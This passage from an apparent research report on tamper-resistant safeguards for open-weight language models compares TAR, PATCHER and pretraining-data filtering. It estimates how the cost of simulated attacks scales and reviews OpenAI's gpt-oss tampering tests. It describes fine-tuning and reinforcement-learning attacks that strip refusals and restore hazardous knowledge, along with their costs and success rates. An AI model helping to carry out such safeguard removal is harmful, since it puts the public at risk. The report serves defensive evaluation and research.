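They measure both quantities every 100 steps of a 500-step attack. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to be averages over the attack, with the integral divided by T.

Suppose two models keep a general accuracy of 0.6 throughout the attack. Each has an error rate of 0.75 while its safeguard holds, which is what random guessing would give, and 0.4 after it fails. If one safeguard fails at step 400 and the other at step 50, both models end the attack with the same product of accuracy and error rate, 0.24. Averaged over the 500 steps, the products are 0.41 and 0.26, so the model that resisted longer scores higher.

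Multiplying the two quantities at each step also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one step and capable at another, and it gives a low score to a safeguard that ruins the model.

TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of the 11 models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested. An undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, and the small model Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358. TAR had a high average error rate on the biosecurity questions (0.917), as a defender would want, but its average accuracy on the general tests was only 0.144.

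Both numbers are worse than random guessing. The TAR model probably often failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognize, as it did in TamperBench. If so, the test understates both the model's hazardous knowledge and its general ability.

The score has other weaknesses as a measure of tamper resistance. In the example above, a model whose safeguard had failed at step 0 would still score 0.24, while one whose safeguard never failed would score 0.45. A capable model with no defense can therefore outscore a defended but less capable one, and a model can score higher just because it never learned much biology. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions per test, so small differences between models mean little.

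Their attacks were also fairly short in terms of data. Because the batches were smaller, each attack used about 4,000 examples, roughly as many as one of TAR's 64-step simulated attacks. They also adapted their attack types from the TAR paper. TAR's low rank therefore reflects its loss of ability more than its response to long or unfamiliar attacks. Still, tracking results throughout an attack is useful for measuring a horizon ratio, especially if testers publish separate curves for safety and ability.

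### Why wider coverage multiplies the cost

A defender who wants protection against more kinds of attack, for more steps, has to pay for both at once. If there are M kinds of attack, and each needs n outer steps with K simulated attacker steps, the total number of attacker steps is

M × n × K

Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six biosecurity attacks, which combined three kinds of training data with two learning rates. If they divided their 750 outer steps evenly, each attack received 125 outer steps, or 8,000 attacker steps.

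Suppose a developer wanted to add LoRA, two more learning rates and a second schedule to the attacks TAR simulated. Three kinds of data, four learning rates, two training methods and two schedules make 48 combinations, eight times as many as TAR covered. With the same number of simulated steps per combination, the total would be 384,000 attacker steps. Protecting against 10,000 steps of attack would also mean raising K, the length of each simulated attack, from 64 to 1,280 steps, if the ratio of protected to simulated steps stayed at about 8. The total would then rise to 7.7 million steps, 160 times TAR's.

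TAR scores several points along one simulated attack. This reduces the computation needed to cover attacks of different lengths, but only when the shorter attack follows the same path as the longer one. An attacker who plans to stop at step 500 may lower the learning rate toward the end, while one who plans 1,000 steps would still be training at a high rate at that point. The defender then has to simulate the two attacks separately. The same applies to two-stage attacks, because the step at which the attacker switches data depends on the planned length.

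The attacker needs only one combination that works. In TamperBench, a complete search of 40 settings for one attack took at most about 41,000 training steps, fewer than the 48,000 attacker steps in TAR's simulations. Some tampering involves no training, so an objective that simulates an attacker's training does not cover it.

The defender may not need to cover every combination, since adding the two-stage attack to TAR also improved resistance to the other 24. If protection often carries over in this way, training on a varied sample of attacks could protect against much of the range with a fraction of the compute. But one added attack type on one model is too little evidence to show how often this happens. An experiment could measure it by training several models with the same total number of attacker steps, divided among 3, 6, 12 or 24 kinds of attack, and then testing them all on kinds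 that were not used in training any of them.

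## Extending the method to frontier-scale models

The largest model on which anyone appears to have tested a defense of this kind is Gemma-3-27B, which Sanyal and colleagues trained with TAR, Booster and their own method, AntiDote. Most of the evidence comes from smaller models. Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR on a model with 8 billion parameters, PATCHER's main experiments used one with 1.5 billion, and MLAC's used one with 4.4 million. A trillion-parameter model such as Mistral Large 4 is 37 times as large as Gemma-3-27B and 125 times as large as the model in the TAR experiments. Nobody seems to have measured a horizon ratio on a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so any estimate for larger models has to start from TAR.

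Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation required for larger models among their method's limitations. Memory alone would not rule out using the method on a trillion-parameter model. By the earlier estimates, the attacker's state, the starting weights and the accumulated gradient take about 160 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. They would take 20 TB for a trillion parameters, enough to fill 250 GPUs with 80 GB each, not counting activations. Simulating a longer attack increases the running time but not this memory total.

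### Running time

TAR's attacker steps run one after another, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and each new attack starts from weights that the defender updated after the previous attack. Over TAR's 750 outer steps, this sequence is 48,000 steps long, and simulating 10,000-step attacks would extend it to 7.5 million.

The table below assumes that each attacker step takes one second and processes 16,384 tokens. The token count is based on the batches of 64 sequences in TAR's simulated attacks and assumes that every sequence was 256 tokens long, the limit for some of TAR's data. The last column compares the total token count with an assumed pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens. The middle row shows the simulation a developer would need for 10,000 steps of protection if the horizon ratio stayed at about 8.

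| Simulated steps (K) | Attacker steps in sequence | Time | Tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 48,000 | 13 hours | 0.8 billion | 0.005% |
| 1,280 | 960,000 | 11 days | 16 billion | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 7.5 million | 87 days | 123 billion | 0.8% |

These figures exclude the defender's own loss evaluations. TAR evaluates the defender's loss about once every four attacker steps, which would add roughly a quarter to both time and tokens if the batches were the same size.

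One second per step is a reasonable guess for an 8-billion-parameter model on TAR's hardware. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ per step. Eight A100 GPUs running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A trillion-parameter model that used all its weights for every token would need 1,000 such GPUs to keep the same pace. Each GPU would do very little work per step and spend more of its time exchanging results with the others, so one second may be optimistic. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not necessarily the communication.

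Sequential time therefore becomes an obstacle well before total computation does. The longest run in the table processes less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining, at about the same computation per token, but it takes almost three months. In pretraining, a developer can finish sooner by spreading larger batches across more GPUs. With batches a thousand times as large, that run's 123 billion tokens would take only 7,500 steps. But a defender can't enlarge the batches without changing the simulated attack, because taking fewer steps on larger batches may lead to different weights.

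Simulating more kinds of attack is easier to do in parallel than simulating longer attacks, which would take more time. A developer could run eight different attacks from the same starting weights on eight groups of machines and average the resulting gradients. For 10,000-step attacks, this would raise the total to about 6.6% of the pretraining tokens but would still take about 87 days. The wider coverage that independent tests suggest is needed would therefore mostly require more computation.

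Averaging several attacks might also let the defender take fewer outer steps, because each update would be less noisy. With 100 outer steps instead of 750, the 10,000-step simulation would take under 12 days. Tamirisa and colleagues used 100 outer steps to protect refusals, where TAR gave little protection, but they averaged over attack lengths instead of over many separate attacks. Whether parallel attacks can replace outer steps is therefore an open question, which a developer could test on a small model with little compute.

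### Savings from reusing attacks

PATCHER saves more time because it reuses each simulated attack for 1,000 defense steps. It needs only 15 attacks, so even if each lasted 10,000 steps, training would take 150,000 attacker steps and 15,000 defense steps. At one second per step, that is about 46 hours instead of 87 days.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* suggests that much of this saving would disappear. Its bound on the error from reuse grows with the attack's length times the number of defense steps that reuse it. PATCHER normally simulates 300 steps, so a 10,000-step attack would raise the bound about 33-fold. To keep the bound where it was, the defender could reuse each attack for only 30 steps and would need 500 attacks, which would take 5 million attacker steps, or 58 days. The bound assumes a small learning rate and is unlikely to be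 accurate for such long attacks, so the 58-day figure casts doubt on the 46-hour figure but is not a better estimate.

The paper also varied the length of the simulation. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps and improved quickly up to 300, but further increases helped less. One explanation in the paper is that the simulated and real attacks use different data, so their paths separate as they get longer. A test with unfamiliar data fits this explanation. When the real attack used examples from the same collection as the simulated one, its success rate on AdvBench was 18.2% against PATCHER and 56.0% against ordinary safety training. With examples from another collection, Toxic-DPO, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%. If data is the main difficulty, extending the simulation from 300 steps to 10,000 would add little protection unless the simulated data resembled the attacker's.

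### The defender's costs and the attacker's

A defender with TAR's settings simulates an attack 750 times, but an attacker may need to run it only once. At a horizon ratio of 8, the defender must simulate about 94 more steps for each additional attack step that the safeguard withstands.

On the assumptions above, a 10,000-step attack on an 8-billion-parameter model takes 22 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the attack costs $44, consistent with Casper and colleagues' estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may cost tens of dollars. Simulating the attack 750 times for the defense would cost about $33,000. For a trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token, both costs would be 125 times as high, about $5,600 for the attack and $4.2 million for the defense.

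A developer that can pay for a trillion-parameter model can probably afford $4.2 million, but the 87-day training run may matter more. If the developer found a flaw in the safeguard after the run, training a corrected version would take another 87 days, and TAR's developers needed several versions before they settled on one.

Attackers can also share their work. Once someone has removed a safeguard, they can publish the modified weights, and nobody else has to repeat the attack. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. So although the defender has to build a safeguard only once to protect against every attacker, the attackers as a group may need to remove it only once.

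*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a far better-funded attacker, who has technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. At the prices above, $1 million would buy about 1.8 million steps on the trillion-parameter model. If the horizon ratio were still 8, the defender would have to simulate 225,000 steps in each attack. Simulating 750 such attacks would take less than a fifth as many tokens as the pretraining run, but running them in sequence would take more than five years. Plain first-order simulation would therefore be too slow against this attacker, even for a developer with unlimited hardware.

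Data may cost the attacker more than computation does. *Deep Ignorance* points out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and suggests that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take expert time. Data on truly dangerous procedures may be even harder to obtain. This could make a safeguard worthwhile even if breaking it takes little computation. However, the expense of data helps only if the attacker needs such data, and Qi and colleagues recovered much of the TAR model's blocked knowledge with ordinary text.

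### Whether larger models need fewer attack steps

These estimates all assume that a trillion-parameter model takes as many steps to attack as an 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models usually learn more from each example, which could shorten an attack, but the defender also has more weights to adjust, which could lengthen it. No published experiment seems to have measured how the number of steps needed to break the same defense changes with model size.

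Hossain and colleagues extended two of TamperBench's attacks to larger undefended models, searching 30 settings for each attack. After LoRA fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86, up from 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, up from 0.83 for the 8B version. With jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89.

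These results show that size alone doesn't protect models with up to 70 billion parameters. More capable models tend to get higher harmfulness scores anyway, so the results don't show that larger models are easier to attack. The scores also measure how harmful each model became, not how quickly. Hossain and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

A failed safeguard probably matters more in a larger model. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They estimated a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. The safety gap is the increase in this product when someone removes the safeguards, and it grew with model size.

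Part of this growth follows from how they define the gap. Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in two models. If the smaller model has a WMDP accuracy of 50% and the larger has 80%, their gaps are 0.40 and 0.64, although the attack changed their behavior equally. The result is just as important for a developer, because the larger model does know more, so a safeguard with the same chance of failure leaves more risk in it.

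If larger models do need fewer attack steps, the effect on the defender is uncertain. Shorter attacks would be quicker to simulate, so the 87-day estimate might fall. But the defense might also fail after fewer steps, which would lower the horizon ratio and require a longer simulation relative to the attack. An experiment could separate these effects by applying one defense to models from the same family with perhaps 1, 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters, then attacking each until the defense failed. It would also need to attack an undefended model of each size, since the number of steps needed to learn the blocked material may change with size even without a defense.

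### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* avoids the simulation entirely. Its researchers remove hazardous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. They did this for biology with a two-stage filter:

1. Search each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology and related subjects. Keep the document if it contains fewer than two of these terms.
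2. Pass the remaining documents to a small text classifier, which estimates whether they contain the unwanted knowledge. Remove those that score above a threshold.

About 92% of pretraining documents passed the first stage, so the slower classifier had to read only the other 8%.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One used unfiltered data. The strongest filter left out the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, 8.4% in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage to restore some harmless documents. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous subjects, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests.

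To test tamper resistance, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. They ran two attacks that changed all the weights and two that used LoRA. The filtered models substantially resisted the attacks for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the defenses applied after training did. If TAR's sequences contained 256 tokens each, the attack used about 37 times as many tokens as TAR's default 500-step test. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid one of the other defenses, did not restore the missing knowledge.

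The researchers left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it computationally intensive and delicate, and because in earlier tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged other abilities. They instead compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, and with a version of circuit breaking that adds adversarial training on the model's activations. They describe this second method as similar to TAR, differing mainly in how it represents the attacker. But it used only four steps of adversarial optimization per training step, so its failure is not evidence about what a longer simulation would achieve.

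Filtering also scales differently, because separate machines can process different documents at the same time. The classifier took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model, almost exactly the share in the last row of the table above, but filtering took only about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs. At that rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about 3,300 GPU-days, or a little over three days on 1,000 GPUs.

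Filtering a dataset takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the model later trained on it, but each simulated attack step takes more as the model grows. With the same filter and data, filtering's share of the training computation would fall from 0.83% to below 0.01% for a model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token. Casper and colleagues caution that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example, and nobody yet knows how much more.

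Developers have to filter the data before pretraining, so filtering can't protect a model that already exists. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed, and may then have to start again. Developers can at least apply TAR to a finished model, and they can retrain the safeguard without repeating pretraining.

The filtered models could still use an answer when the researchers supplied a passage containing it, so a model with a search tool might find what it had never learned. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behavior. In tests of another team's models, filtering out toxic and harmful text did not consistently make refusals harder to remove.

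The 10,000-step result also does not apply to every attack. In the rescaling experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, one of these filtered models caught up with the unfiltered model within 293 steps. It caught up only on the attacker's own training questions, which shows fast learning but not necessarily recovery of the wider subject.

The models were also small and trained on little data by current standards. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. They did not train the models to follow instructions. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning, since someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost.

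### Filtering and tampering tests at OpenAI

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters released in 2025, provides evidence about filtering at a larger scale. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and reduced several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, they compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose biology data had not been reduced. After both models were trained to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss-120b was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so reducing the data had no substantial effect.

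This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. A model that sees half as many biology documents may still see most facts many times, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter was designed to remove nearly every document on the subject. The models also differed in size by a factor of 17, so the comparison can't rule out that filtering becomes less effective at scale. A developer who relies on filtering would need to test the finished model rather than assume that a partial filter gives partial protection.

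Wallace and colleagues ran such tests on gpt-oss before its release. They acted as the attacker and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts at a task. One run rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. With only mild adjustment of the training settings, it reduced refusals to nearly 0% and preserved the model's general abilities. Other runs aimed to maximize the model's capability in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it worked on hacking competition problems.

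The fine-tuned model improved substantially on several biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own tests it generally scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model, with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models. They say these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

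The comparison probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to other open-weight models, since Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models in the same way. Their conclusion also depends on what was available in 2025, so it is no reassurance about a later model whose capabilities exceed the threshold once someone has removed its safeguards.

OpenAI's approach requires much less of the safeguard than TAR does. OpenAI assumed that a capable attacker would remove the refusals and measured what the attacker would gain. It didn't need to know how many steps the refusals survived, so its tests provide no horizon ratio. They do provide a realistic example of reinforcement learning, an attack that current defenses rarely simulate. TAR's simulated attackers train on fixed examples, while an attacker who uses reinforcement learning has to generate answers, and sometimes browse the web,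 before each update. Simulating this for a large model would take far more than one second per step.

### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded language-model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. None of these documents mentioned tamper-resistance training. Only OpenAI reported tests in which the developer tampered with its own model. Six of the ten families' documents mentioned filtering or choosing data for safety, often in a few sentences. The reports for several well-known image and video generators mentioned neither tamper-resistance training nor tampering tests.

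Casper and colleagues suggest that developers whose reports don't mention these methods may not be using them, may be using them without saying so, or may be waiting for methods that work. For models of ordinary size, the computation estimated above is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since TAR's published version would take only hours on eight GPUs if each step took one second. The loss of ordinary ability is a more likely obstacle, because a developer competing for users would find it hard to accept a 12-point fall on MMLU in return for protection against a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

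Casper and colleagues say that private companies have limited incentives to develop safeguards against tampering, which can resist it only to some degree. Their review describes practice in 2025, before newer models such as Mistral Large 4. Published tampering tests on trillion-parameter models would be useful even without a new defense, because they would show how many optimization steps an attacker needs and therefore how many a defender should plan to simulate.
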